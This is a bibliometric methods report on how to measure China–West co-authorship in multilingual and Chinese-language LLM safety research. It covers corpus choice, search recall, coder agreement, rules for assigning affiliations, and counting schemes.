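# Bibliometric evidence on China–West co-authorship in multilingual language-model safety research

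## The question and the evidence available

Multilingual safety research studies harmful, biased or unreliable output from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two or more languages. Chinese-language safety research studies the same problems in Chinese alone, although the papers themselves may be in English. Researchers in China, Western countries and elsewhere contribute to both, and some papers have co-authors from both China and the West. Nobody seems to have directly counted how much of the research is co-authored in this way. The only evidence available comes from related counts, each of which covers part of the question.

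*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe language model as one that avoids harmful, illegal, toxic, dangerous or biased content and remains useful. Developers make models safe largely through extra training, in which people rate answers and the model learns from the ratings to decline certain requests. Most of the training material and test questions are in English, and what a model learns from them does not carry over reliably to other languages. A model that declines a request in English may fulfil it in a language it saw little of in training.

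*All Languages Matter* (2023) shows the gap with a set of 2,800 test items, 200 for each of 14 safety issues. Professional translators put the items into other languages, for a total of ten, so the same model can be tested on the same items in each language. The version of ChatGPT available at the time scored 99.0 for harmlessness in English, 91.9 in Chinese and 62.6 in Bengali, according to a table that *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) takes from that paper.

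OpenAI has long since replaced that model. A newer test of other models, using a different measure, also found a gap. Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom asked two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, the same set of questions in ten languages, and human annotators judged the answers. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, both in Mandarin and Japanese and in languages with less training data, such as Kiswahili. Every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. In Mandarin, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions anyway. On privacy, however, English answers scored below those in other languages. The results come from a single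 run per language, so small differences deserve little weight.

Translated questions can miss what is specific to Chinese, which is presumably one reason a separate Chinese-language literature exists. Yong and colleagues mention a vulgar Chinese word that can be an insult or praise for someone with remarkable talent. For *All Languages Matter*, the researchers wanted questions that would work in any language, so they removed by hand sentences associated with Chinese culture. A dataset for Chinese alone can keep such material. ChineseSafe, one of the Chinese datasets listed in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), has about 205,000 entries. Its categories include political sensitivity and "variant/homophonic words", meaning altered words and words swapped for others that sound the same.

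### Why people ask who writes it

An episode in the government test shows why authorship might matter. Canada's AI safety institute translated the Cantonese questions into the Hong Kong dialect for a Hong Kong setting, but its annotators judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some questions no longer worked as tests. One concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired under Canadian law in 2016. Annotators elsewhere would have applied different laws and customs, and might have judged some answers differently. The report names no organization from China among the participants, although Mandarin and Cantonese were two of the ten languages.

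*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) makes the general version of this argument for research on AI bias. It argues that the groups that dominate a field influence which harms count as central and which benchmarks and definitions other people adopt. That is plausible, but the paper's data describe who writes the papers and do not test whether a different mix of authors would have produced different benchmarks.

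Other people ask because of relations between governments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for and against cooperation. Rival states have reason to work together when a risk crosses borders and no single state can manage it. Academics may simply want a colleague's expertise, which in multilingual work could be a native command of the language. But joint safety research can also make models more capable, help a rival catch up, or expose sensitive information. People who want more cooperation and people who want less therefore both want to know how much co-authorship there is.

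Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish coordination, in which parties acknowledge a shared view or pursue a common goal in parallel, from collaboration, in which they pursue the goal jointly. For example, a ministerial statement signed by 27 countries is coordination, while a paper that researchers in Beijing and Boston write together is collaboration. A count of co-authorship includes only this kind of collaboration.

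### What a co-authored paper shows and leaves out

Bibliometrics measures research through publication records, which show who wrote a paper, at which institution, with whom, and who cited it. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) notes that research institutions, governments and funding bodies use bibliometric indicators to quantify output, impact and collaboration. Co-authorship means that two or more people share authorship of a paper. An affiliation is the institution that an author gives on the paper, and it shows where the author works, not nationality or origin. An author can list affiliations in more than one country, as Tek Raj Chhetri does in the paper by Shrestha and colleagues, giving both a research centre in Nepal and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

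A shared byline is fairly good evidence that people worked together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which maps the communities around AI safety and AI ethics, relies on co-authorship because it shows collaboration most directly, whereas citations are a noisy signal of what researchers took from one another. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) treats co-authorship as an indirect trace, visible only after a publication lag. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the second is about the influence of the states and funders behind research, whose decisions show up in bylines late and indirectly. For establishing whether two people produced a paper together, the byline is about as direct as public evidence gets. The lag still matters to anyone using the figures to study policy, since a drop in joint papers this year may be the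 result of fewer projects starting some years ago.

Much of the contact between researchers never leads to co-authorship. Two researchers who improve their ideas by talking at a workshop may leave no bibliometric record. Shared data leaves a citation at most, which a count of co-authors ignores. For example, SafetyPrompts, a Chinese dataset of 100,000 entries, is free to download. If a European team builds on it without inviting its makers to be co-authors, the resulting paper counts as purely European, however much it relies on their work.

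Company work is even harder to observe. Yong and colleagues examined 24 highly ranked models whose developers had published system reports describing how they built and tested them. Twenty of the models had wide multilingual support, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and testing. The other developers may have skipped this work or done it without reporting it. Counting papers can't distinguish between these possibilities, and it also misses any exchange between company researchers in China and the West that led to a product but not a publication.

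A byline can also overstate an author's contribution, because it lists someone who commented on a draft in the same way as someone who ran the experiments. For this reason, Shrestha and colleagues count first authors separately from all authors, as a rough sign of who led the work.

### The shares to measure

The set of papers a count covers is its corpus. Each paper's class depends on its authors' affiliations. On a Chinese-only paper, all authors give affiliations in China, and on a Western-only paper, all give affiliations in Western countries. A China–West paper has at least one affiliation of each kind. "Western" is a convention here that covers the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the EU, Norway, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand. A class's share is the number of papers in it divided by the size of the corpus.

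The three shares need not add up to 100%, because some papers belong to none of these classes. What remains are papers with at least one author at a third-country institution, meaning one in neither China nor the West, and without affiliations from both China and the West. In symbols, with *N* papers in the corpus,

*C* + *W* + *X* + *R* = *N*,

where *C* stands for the Chinese-only papers, *W* for the Western-only ones, *X* for the China–West ones and *R* for the remainder. The figure that most people have in mind when they ask about cooperation is *X*/*N*.

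A paper from Tsinghua University in Beijing and Stanford University, for example, is a China–West paper, even if it also has an author from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. A paper from only Tsinghua and Nanyang belongs to the remainder. The review by Krasnodębska and colleagues, who all work in Warsaw, is Western-only. The one by Lemofouet and colleagues belongs to the remainder because it combines institutions in Cameroon, Nigeria and South Africa with others in Europe and the United States. The paper by Bucknall and colleagues on cooperation between rivals has no author with an affiliation in China. Dropping the remainder from the corpus inflates the other shares, so a careful analyst reports it.

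Published country tables usually show how many papers each country contributed to, not how often countries co-authored papers with each other. Whole counting gives every country on a paper full credit, so national shares can add up to more than 100%. Fractional counting divides one credit per paper among its authors or countries, so the shares add up to 100%.

Neither method gives *X*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a whole count covers 100 papers, of which 50 have an author in China and 60 have an author in the West. At least 10 papers must have both, since 50 and 60 make 110, and as many as 50 could, so the joint share could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Data on pairs of countries narrow this range considerably, but adding up the pairs gives too high a total, because a paper with authors in China, the United States and Britain counts as both a Chinese–American paper and a Chinese–British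 one. An exact figure requires checking each paper.

### Which source records what

Several groups have surveyed the safety literature by language. Yong and colleagues labelled nearly 300 publications by safety topic and languages studied. Krasnodębska and colleagues recorded details of 43 studies, including their languages, datasets, models and methods, but not where their authors work. Lemofouet and colleagues sorted 50 studies by training methods, risks, benchmarks and the transfer of safety between languages.

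Country counts have the opposite gap. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counts AI safety articles with at least one author at an organisation in a given country. It covers only articles written in English. These can include studies of Chinese prompts, but ETO's tables do not mark them. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, counts Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models and identifies the main research groups behind them. In July 2026, Concordia AI announced a new edition of the report, with a companion website, in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

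Other studies count collaboration directly, but most cover a broader subject than multilingual language-model safety. Bucknall and colleagues chart the countries with which American researchers co-author AI safety papers. Shrestha and colleagues count joint papers by pairs of countries for research on AI bias, which is a part of safety. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) links two countries whenever researchers from both co-author a paper. It draws on nearly two million papers on all AI topics, dating from 1990 to 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

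| Source | Safety topic | Language studied | Authors' countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lemofouet and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| ETO | Yes | No | Yes, but no joint papers |
| *The State of AI Safety in China* | Yes | No | China only |
| Bucknall and colleagues | Yes | No | Partners of US authors |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Bias only | No | Yes, with country pairs |
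| *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* | No | No | Yes, with country pairs |

No row has a full yes in all three columns, and combining rows is risky. The share of papers with authors from both China and the West could be quite different for papers on Chinese than for AI safety papers as a whole. Researchers who study Chinese prompts may be more likely to work in China, which would raise the Chinese-only share. Western groups may also look for Chinese partners when they need native speakers, which would raise the joint share. We can't tell from the wider figures which effect is stronger.

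The easiest way to close the gap is to start from the language surveys. Authors normally list their affiliations on the first page of a paper, and Krasnodębska and colleagues have put their extracted data online in a dashboard, so someone could add a column for countries by hand. Any errors or omissions in the survey's list of papers would carry over into the result.

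## Choosing the papers to count

The share of joint papers depends on the corpus, and no standard list of multilingual safety papers exists. Yong and colleagues, Krasnodębska and colleagues and Lemofouet and colleagues each drew up their own list for a review of the literature. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, catalogued 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, in any language. (The Chinese dataset SafetyPrompts is a separate project, and one of the 144.)

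### Venues

Yong and colleagues took papers only from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) family of conferences and workshops, which includes the large conferences ACL and EMNLP. They expected more linguistically diverse work there than at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main general conferences on machine learning.

Searching only ACL-family venues leaves out a lot of safety research, though it makes sense for a study of languages. Of the 144 datasets in the *SafetyPrompts* catalogue, 68 appeared at ACL-family venues, 33 at machine-learning conferences, and 11 elsewhere. Another 28 had only a preprint, a paper posted online without peer review, and four had only a blog post. An ACL-only search would therefore have missed 76 datasets, more than half. It would miss the paper that introduced MultiJail, a multilingual test set that includes Chinese, because that paper appeared at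 ICLR.

Counting only main conferences would leave out a larger share of the non-English work than of the English-only work. In the corpus of Yong and colleagues, 25% of the papers on a single language other than English came from workshops, compared with 17% of the English-only papers.

### Search words, precision and recall

Yong and colleagues kept papers from their selected venues whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety". They read the resulting papers, nearly 300 from 2020 to 2024, and found that 28% were unrelated to language-model safety.

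Two measures describe how well a search like this works:

precision = relevant papers found / all papers found

recall = relevant papers found / all relevant papers that exist

The keyword search thus had a precision of 72%. Its recall is unknown, because measuring it would require a complete list of the relevant papers. Low recall is worse than low precision because it is harder to fix. Irrelevant papers take time to read, but a reader can discard them, as Yong and colleagues did, whereas reading the search results does not reveal the relevant papers that the search missed.

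The recall was probably well below 100%. Many papers on toxic language or social bias never use the word "safety", which is why Röttger and colleagues decided against a keyword search. They note that combinations such as "language model", "safety" and "dataset" return thousands of results on Google Scholar and still miss relevant work. Instead, they started with 44 datasets they knew of, added 51 by asking for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, and found another 49 by following the references in the papers. CSET uses a machine classifier instead of keywords, and Concordia AI selects papers by hand.

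Keywords can also distort a trend. Yong and colleagues found 34 relevant papers from 2023 and 153 from 2024, more than four times as many. Over the same two years, the number of new datasets in *SafetyPrompts* rose only from 43 to 59. The number of papers that introduce no dataset may have grown faster, but some of the increase could also come from researchers calling work "safety" that they would earlier have called something else.

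Krasnodębska and colleagues used a longer query on Google Scholar. A paper had to match one term from each of several groups, such as "toxicity detection" or "bias mitigation" for the topic and "monolingual", "multilingual" or "cross-lingual" for the languages. Lemofouet and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar, arXiv and OpenAlex, with language terms that included "low-resource", "multilingual", "Hausa" and "Swahili". Neither query includes the word "Chinese", so both could easily miss a study whose models are described only as Chinese, without the word "multilingual" or "monolingual".

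### Screening by hand

The Google Scholar query returned about 2,500 papers, and the review ended with 43. The researchers read titles and abstracts in the order Google Scholar ranked them and stopped at page 10, after two pages in a row contained nothing new. At Google Scholar's default of ten results per page, they screened about 100 papers and left out the other 2,400 without looking at them.

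From those pages they kept 43 candidates. They found 19 more in the references and supplementary materials of the *SafetyPrompts* review. AI2 Paper Finder, an AI search tool, returned 75 papers, ten of which were judged relevant by at least one of two reviewers, a precision of 13%. Removing duplicates left 68 candidates. After reading the full texts, they kept 43, which is coincidentally the same number as in the first batch.

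The first search, on Google Scholar, found 43 of the 68 candidates the team eventually collected, or about 63%. Its true recall could be a good deal lower, since there may be papers that none of the three searches found.

The last step matters most for a count of Chinese work. Krasnodębska and colleagues say that they omitted papers on only one language because these resembled the others in method and findings. Yet their criteria admit studies of a single language other than English, and their final set still includes ten single-language datasets, including the Chinese benchmarks ChineseSafe and CHiSafetyBench. They must therefore have applied the rule to only some of these papers. They removed 25 candidates in total at the full-text stage, but they do not report how many were single-language papers or which languages those papers studied.

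A strict version of the rule would remove at least 38% of the datasets that include Chinese in the *SafetyPrompts* catalogue, because it would drop single-language datasets. The catalogue has ten datasets in Chinese alone and 16 that combine English with at least one other language. If all 16 include Chinese, the rule would remove ten of 26, and if fewer do, it would remove a larger share. Chinese would also lose more datasets than any other language except English, because Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have only one single-language dataset each.

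Lemofouet and colleagues left most of the screening to software. They had about 1,500 records, or 1,300 without duplicates. A script that scored papers by year and keywords cut these to 242. The team then used Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, to screen each paper by its title, abstract and metadata, which left 70. They checked the papers excluded at this stage, found none of them useful, and reduced the 70 to 50 by hand. This check tested the recall of Claude's screening, and the other reviews describe nothing like it. It did not cover the script, which had already discarded more than 1,000 papers.

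That review covers low-resource languages, so it leaves out most work on Mandarin, though it includes a Tibetan dataset. A count of countries based on it would therefore include some research on China's minority languages but very little on Mandarin.

### Coding the languages

Yong and colleagues sorted each remaining paper into one of three groups: English only, one language other than English, or two or more languages. When a paper didn't name the language it studied, as was the case for 50.6% of the English-only papers, the team looked up the datasets it had used.

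Their yearly counts combine the two groups that go beyond English. The last two columns in the table follow from the counts.

| Year | English only | Other papers | Share of other papers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14.3% | 5 |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27.3% | 5 |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15.4% | 9 |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 23.5% | 18 |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 22.9% | 83 |
| Total | 169 | 49 | 22.5% | 120 |

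The total is 218 papers, which is the real size of the corpus. The "nearly 300" in the paper's abstract includes the false positives.

Yong and colleagues write that the imbalance has become more pronounced over time. The absolute gap did grow, from 5 papers to 83, but work beyond English was about 23% of the corpus in both 2023 and 2024. Both kinds of paper grew more than fourfold between those years, and the gap widened because English papers started from a much larger base. The earlier shares vary widely, but they mean very little with only 7 to 13 papers a year. The figures are therefore no evidence that researchers have been turning away from other languages.

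Chinese is the second most studied language in this corpus, appearing about a tenth as often as English. English appears in roughly 190 papers, so Chinese appears in about 20, mostly in studies that cover several languages. In the review by Krasnodębska and colleagues, Chinese ranks second to English with 22 mentions, followed by French with 19 and Italian with 18.

Both figures are small for measuring co-authorship. With 20 papers, reclassifying a single one moves the joint share by five percentage points.

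The 49 papers beyond English also don't quite match the scope of a study of Chinese and multilingual safety research, because they include work on a single language other than Chinese, such as a study of disinformation in Bulgarian and one of offensive language in Nepali. Anyone reusing the data has to remove these, which requires the label for each paper and not just the yearly totals. Krasnodębska and colleagues treat Simplified and Traditional Chinese as one language because not every paper specifies which it used, so their language column can't separate material written for mainland China from material written for Taiwan or Hong Kong.

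ACL-family conferences may already hold better data on which languages each paper studies. According to Yong and colleagues, authors can list these languages when they submit a paper through OpenReview, the online submission system, but the organisers keep this field private. If they published it, nobody would have to code the languages of those papers by hand.

### Checks between coders

Two people who read the same paper may label it differently. To see how often, Yong and colleagues had two annotators independently label each of four separate sets of 20 papers.

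For yes-or-no questions and topics they report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of papers on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.83 for the safety topic, 0.81 for whether a paper covers a language other than English, and 0.80 for whether it names its languages.

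The correction for chance is needed because most papers are English-only. Suppose 23% of the papers in a set go beyond English. Two coders who assigned that label at random, at the same rate, would still agree about 65% of the time. A kappa of 0.81 then means that the actual coders agreed on about 93% of the papers, or all but one or two in a set of 20. That is good enough for comparing English with everything else, but less so for the Chinese papers alone, where one or two errors among 20 papers would noticeably affect the result.

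The team measured agreement on a paper's full list of languages with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of languages that both coders listed by the number that at least one listed. If one coder writes English, Chinese and Arabic and the other writes only English and Chinese, the score is two thirds. The average was 0.96, but English-only papers, where both coders write one word, presumably account for much of this high score, so it may overstate the agreement on long lists.

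Krasnodębska and colleagues checked their data less thoroughly. Four researchers tried out the form on one article, then one researcher extracted the data from each paper and a second repeated the work for only two papers. They report no agreement score. In the *SafetyPrompts* project, two authors reviewed every candidate dataset, but they don't report a score either. None of these checks measures recall, because coders can only agree or disagree about papers they already have.

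### A catalogue that records affiliations

*SafetyPrompts* is the only one of the four reviews with an online spreadsheet that records 23 pieces of information about each dataset, including its languages, publication venue and authors' affiliations. The spreadsheet covers datasets up to December 17, 2024. Röttger and colleagues publish no figure for co-authorship between countries, but someone could work one out by assigning a country to each of the 156 institutions listed, which would be much less work than opening every paper.

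The paper does rank institutions. Stanford University and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, come first, with authors on 15 datasets each. Nearly all of the top twenty are American. The exceptions it names are Bocconi University in Milan with 11 datasets, the University of Oxford with five, and Tsinghua University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong with four each. Alibaba is fifth in a separate ranking of companies, also with four.

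This ranking is weak evidence of who writes safety research in Chinese, because 113 of the 144 datasets are in English only. Röttger and colleagues suggest that the lack of other languages partly reflects who publishes. The ranking also counts datasets rather than papers. One 2024 paper, co-written by Röttger, accounts for six of the 144, so each institution on it is credited six times.

The way the team found the datasets may also contribute. Three of the four authors work at Bocconi, the highest-ranked institution outside the United States. The first 44 datasets came partly from what the authors already knew, and people know their own colleagues' work best. This may have raised Bocconi's rank, though the rank may well be deserved. The next 51 datasets came from appeals on Twitter and Reddit, which are both blocked in mainland China. Following references afterwards would correct some of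 this, but only for datasets that other papers in the catalogue cite.

The spreadsheet has 26 datasets usable for Chinese and multilingual work, ten Chinese-only and 16 multilingual. Each dataset accounts for almost four percentage points of any share calculated from them, so the result would be a coarse first estimate.

### How the choices tilt the national shares

Low recall distorts the shares only when recall differs between the classes. If a search finds half the Chinese-only papers, half the Western-only papers and half the joint ones, the corpus shrinks but the shares stay the same.

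A search that overlooks Chinese work can make cooperation look more common than it is. Suppose a literature has 100 papers, of which 40 are Chinese-only, 40 Western-only, ten joint and ten in the remainder, and a search finds 40% of the Chinese-only papers and 80% of all the others. The corpus then has 16 Chinese-only papers, 32 Western-only, eight joint and eight in the remainder, 64 in total. The Chinese-only share has fallen from 40% to 25%, while the joint share has risen from 10% to 12.5%, although the search missed two of the joint papers.

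**Chinese-language journals.** Restricting a corpus to papers written in English probably lowers the Chinese-only share and raises the other three, because articles in Chinese-language journals are very likely written entirely by researchers working in China. Few Western researchers could help write them. Lemofouet and colleagues include only English papers and acknowledge that they may miss locally published research. The other reviews do not state such a rule, but their English search words and international venues have nearly the same effect. The size of the effect depends on how many Chinese-language articles exist, which none of the four reviews tried to find out. Searching for these articles would have low precision, because the usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security and would return a lot of work on network security.

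A corpus limited to peer-reviewed papers would omit some of the main Chinese-language resources. The reviews cite ChineseSafe, CHiSafetyBench and the Chinese SafetyPrompts dataset as preprints. Judging by the names of the accounts that host them, they come from the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, the telecoms company China Unicom and a group at Tsinghua. Leaving out preprints would therefore probably understate the Chinese-only share of Chinese-language research. For multilingual research, the direction of the error is less clear, because Western groups, including Meta, have also released multilingual datasets with only a preprint.

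Including preprints means matching each one with any later conference version so that the same work isn't counted twice. The two versions can have different years. Röttger and colleagues date the test set Sorry-Bench to 2024 and cite the preprint, while Krasnodębska and colleagues date it to 2025.

**Language-processing venues versus other venues.** It is hard to say which way limiting the corpus to ACL-family venues biases the count. Yong and colleagues chose these venues for the variety of languages studied there, not for where authors work. If Chinese groups send a larger share of their safety papers to machine-learning or security conferences than Western groups do, an ACL-only corpus understates their contribution, and if they send a smaller share, it overstates it. The *SafetyPrompts* spreadsheet could settle this for datasets, since it lists venues next to affiliations. It would help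 little with security conferences, because at most 11 of its datasets appeared at venues outside the ACL family and the machine-learning conferences.

Authors in China probably write most of the papers that study only Chinese. If so, excluding single-language papers almost certainly lowers the share of papers written only by authors in China. The effect on the share written jointly by Chinese and Western authors is less certain, because some of the excluded papers may come from Western groups with Chinese partners.

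None of these choices has one right answer for every purpose, so the practical approach is to build the widest corpus the budget allows, label each paper by venue, publication status, language studied and language of writing, and calculate the shares with and without each group. If the joint share hardly changes, the choice of corpus matters less than it might seem. But if it ranges from, say, 8% to 20%, the report's finding is that range, because a single figure from any one corpus would mislead.

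## Assigning papers to countries

The next step is to sort the listed papers into Chinese-only, Western-only, China–West and other papers. The title pages contain nearly all the information needed. Most papers take a minute or two to classify, but some common cases, such as an author at a Chinese company's Singapore office, can reasonably be classified in more than one way, and the choice can change each group's share of the total.

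### The procedure

1. Copy every author and every affiliation from the title page, along with any footnotes about internships or visits. Affiliations can differ between a preprint and its conference version, so use the same kind of version throughout.
2. Find the country of each affiliation. If the title page doesn't give one, look the institution up. The Research Organization Registry, a free online database, has locations for most universities and many companies.
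3. Put each affiliation into one of four groups: mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, the West, or elsewhere.
4. Assign the class. Affiliations in both China and the West make a China–West paper, whatever else is on the list. Any other paper with an institution elsewhere belongs to the remainder. The papers still left have all their affiliations on one side, so they are Chinese-only or Western-only.
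5. Keep a note of every doubtful decision, so that someone else can reverse it and recalculate.

A paper's class depends on every affiliation its authors list. If one author of an otherwise Chinese paper lists both Beijing and Singapore, the paper goes into the remainder. A looser rule would require only that each author have at least one affiliation in China, which can change the class of one paper discussed below.

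Finding the countries takes the most work. Only two of the ten title pages in the worked example below give a location for every institution, and a missing location can change how a paper is classified. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to be safe in several languages, lists one author at Monash University without naming a campus. Monash's main campus is in Melbourne, but it has another in Malaysia. The paper counts as China–West if the author is in Melbourne but falls into the remainder if the author is in Malaysia. Melbourne is the natural assumption, but the listing does not confirm it.

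Title pages are a more reliable source of affiliations than publication records. The conference record for the review by Yong and colleagues has "Suzhou, China" in its address field because the 2025 EMNLP conference took place there. The authors work at Brown University in Rhode Island and at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere. A script that treated the address field as an affiliation would misclassify this paper, and every other Western-only paper from that conference, as a China–West collaboration.

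The language a paper studies is not a reliable guide to where its authors work. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) compares how models respond to harmful requests in Simplified Chinese and many other languages, but all nine of its authors list American universities as their affiliations. Title-page layouts also cause problems for software. *The Language Barrier* marks affiliations with playing-card suits, where most papers use numbers. For a corpus of a few hundred papers, reading the title pages by hand is probably safer than extracting affiliations with a program.

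### Hong Kong and Macau

Hong Kong and Macau are special administrative regions of China, which is a good reason to count them as China. But their universities operate under different laws from those on the mainland and have their own public funding, and the international standard for country codes gives each territory its own code. A study of contact between mainland researchers and the West may therefore need to count them separately.

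*All Languages Matter*, the paper with the ten-language test set, changes category depending on how Hong Kong is classified. Four of its seven authors list the Chinese University of Hong Kong, five list Tencent AI Lab, and one lists the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen; three list two institutions each. The paper is Chinese-only if Hong Kong counts as China, and otherwise belongs to the remainder, because two authors list only the university in Hong Kong.

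The Shenzhen campus is on the mainland, but its name includes "Hong Kong", so a search for that term in the affiliations would assign it to the wrong place.

The classification of Hong Kong affects the joint share when a paper has institutions in Hong Kong and the West but none on the mainland. For example, a paper from Hong Kong and Boston is a China–West paper if Hong Kong counts as China, and otherwise part of the remainder. None of the ten papers in the worked example has this combination or an affiliation in Macau, but a larger corpus could easily include several such papers. Keeping Hong Kong and Macau in their own column allows the shares to be calculated both ways. A larger corpus would also need a stated rule for Taiwan.

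### Company laboratories

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MultiJail test set. Three of its four authors list the Singapore branch of DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba. These affiliations count as Singaporean by location but Chinese by headquarters.

The lab's location fits better with the purpose of an affiliation, which is to show where the author works. The company's headquarters may be more useful to readers who want to know which country's companies direct the research, or which government could put pressure on them. A lab's location is also weak evidence of where its managers are.

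The headquarters rule raises the joint share when company labs abroad write mostly with local universities, and lowers it when they write mostly with colleagues from the home country. For example, a paper by Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's lab in Beijing, and Tsinghua University would be Chinese-only by location but China–West by headquarters. If the same lab wrote a paper with Microsoft colleagues in the United States, it would be China–West by location but Western-only by headquarters. None of the ten papers lists a Western company's lab in China, but Concordia AI had to decide where to place both Microsoft Research Asia and ByteDance for its own count.

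Analysts often cannot apply the location rule strictly because companies leave out their location. *All Languages Matter*, for example, gives no location for Tencent AI Lab. This report assigns the lab to China by default because Tencent has its headquarters in Shenzhen, but an author in one of the company's American offices would make this a China–West paper. The report assigns Cohere Labs to Canada on the same basis. Analysts who use headquarters in such cases should mark them, since they are not assigned by location.

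### Authors with two or more affiliations

In *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2024) translated an English test set into Mandarin and added questions about sensitive topics in China. The last of the nine authors, Timothy Baldwin, lists affiliations with the company LibrAI, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, and the University of Melbourne, which is the only Western university on the title page. Another author lists Tsinghua. The Melbourne and Tsinghua affiliations make this a China–West paper, although most of the authors work at neither a Chinese nor a Western university.

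It is better to count every affiliation, and accept that some are minor, than to count only each author's first. Counting only the first would drop Melbourne and move the paper to the remainder. The order is also weak evidence of which affiliation is the main one. On title pages that use numbers, authors with several affiliations have them in ascending order, so the first is the one with the lowest number. On the MultiJail paper, Sinno Jialin Pan lists Nanyang Technological University in Singapore first and the Chinese University of Hong Kong second, yet his email address is at the university in Hong Kong. Counting only first affiliations would put that entire paper in Singapore, even though its authors also list institutions in Hangzhou and Hong Kong.

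*Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), the English test set on which the Chinese one is based, lists the same three institutions as Baldwin and none in China. It would therefore belong to the remainder, although it covers only English and so would not be in the corpus anyway. The Chinese version became a China–West paper because people from Tsinghua and MiraclePlus, another organisation, joined the group. Here the change of class does reflect a new collaboration, even if Melbourne's part in it depends on one author's third affiliation.

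Double affiliations can also suggest cooperation where there was none. If a researcher writes a paper alone and lists both Tsinghua and Stanford, the procedure counts it as a China–West paper even though it has no co-author. An analyst can flag the papers that would lose their China–West status if each author could count for only one side. The Chinese dataset would keep that status because Baldwin and the author at Tsinghua are different people.

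A paper with affiliations in two countries is not necessarily a China–West collaboration. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) is international but Western-only, because all three authors list Queen Mary University of London and Purver also lists the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia.

### Interns and visitors

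According to a footnote in *All Languages Matter*, three of the authors did the work as interns at Tencent AI Lab. Each lists both Tencent and a university. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026), Yoon did the work while visiting the Georgia Institute of Technology, where the other two authors work, but lists only Korea University.

The simplest rule is to count the affiliations that authors list and ignore the footnotes. The result then depends on how each group lists affiliations, but the alternative is to judge how long a visit must last to count as working somewhere. Changing Yoon's affiliation to Georgia Tech would move Yoon's paper from the remainder to the Western-only class. Removing Tencent from the interns' affiliations would not change the class of *All Languages Matter*, because their universities are in Hong Kong and Shenzhen and other authors list Tencent.

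Long-term arrangements between a company and a university also give authors two affiliations. Yue Deng, first author of the MultiJail paper, was in a joint doctoral programme of DAMO Academy and Nanyang, and lists both. It makes sense to count both, since the programme involves both institutions.

The MultiJail paper acknowledges a grant from Microsoft Research Asia. A funder is not an affiliation, so the grant doesn't add a Western or Chinese institution to the paper.

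### One foreign author among many

*MPO* has 11 authors, of whom six list the Harbin Institute of Technology in north-eastern China, four list universities in Singapore, and one lists Monash University in Australia. The Monash affiliation is enough to make it a China–West paper under the definition used here.

This paper gets the same class as one with five authors on each side. A stricter definition could require at least two authors from each side, or a minimum share of the authors, but any such threshold is arbitrary and penalises small groups. A two-author minimum, for example, would exclude a paper with one author in Beijing and one in Boston, which is a clear case of cooperation. It is better to keep the definition and record how many authors are on each side, so that readers can apply their own threshold.

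### Whole and fractional counting

The class of a paper shows whether both sides took part. Whole and fractional counting measure how much of the literature to credit to each country. In whole counting, country *k* receives

*w*ₖ = 1 if at least one author lists an affiliation in *k*, and 0 otherwise.

Fractional counting by author first divides the credit for a paper equally among its *A* authors, and then divides each author's part equally among that author's affiliations:

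*f*ₖ = (1/*A*) × Σ (*m*ₐₖ / *m*ₐ)

The sum is over the authors. Author *a* lists *m*ₐ affiliations, of which *m*ₐₖ are in country *k*. Under either method, a country's share of a corpus is its total credit divided by the number of papers.

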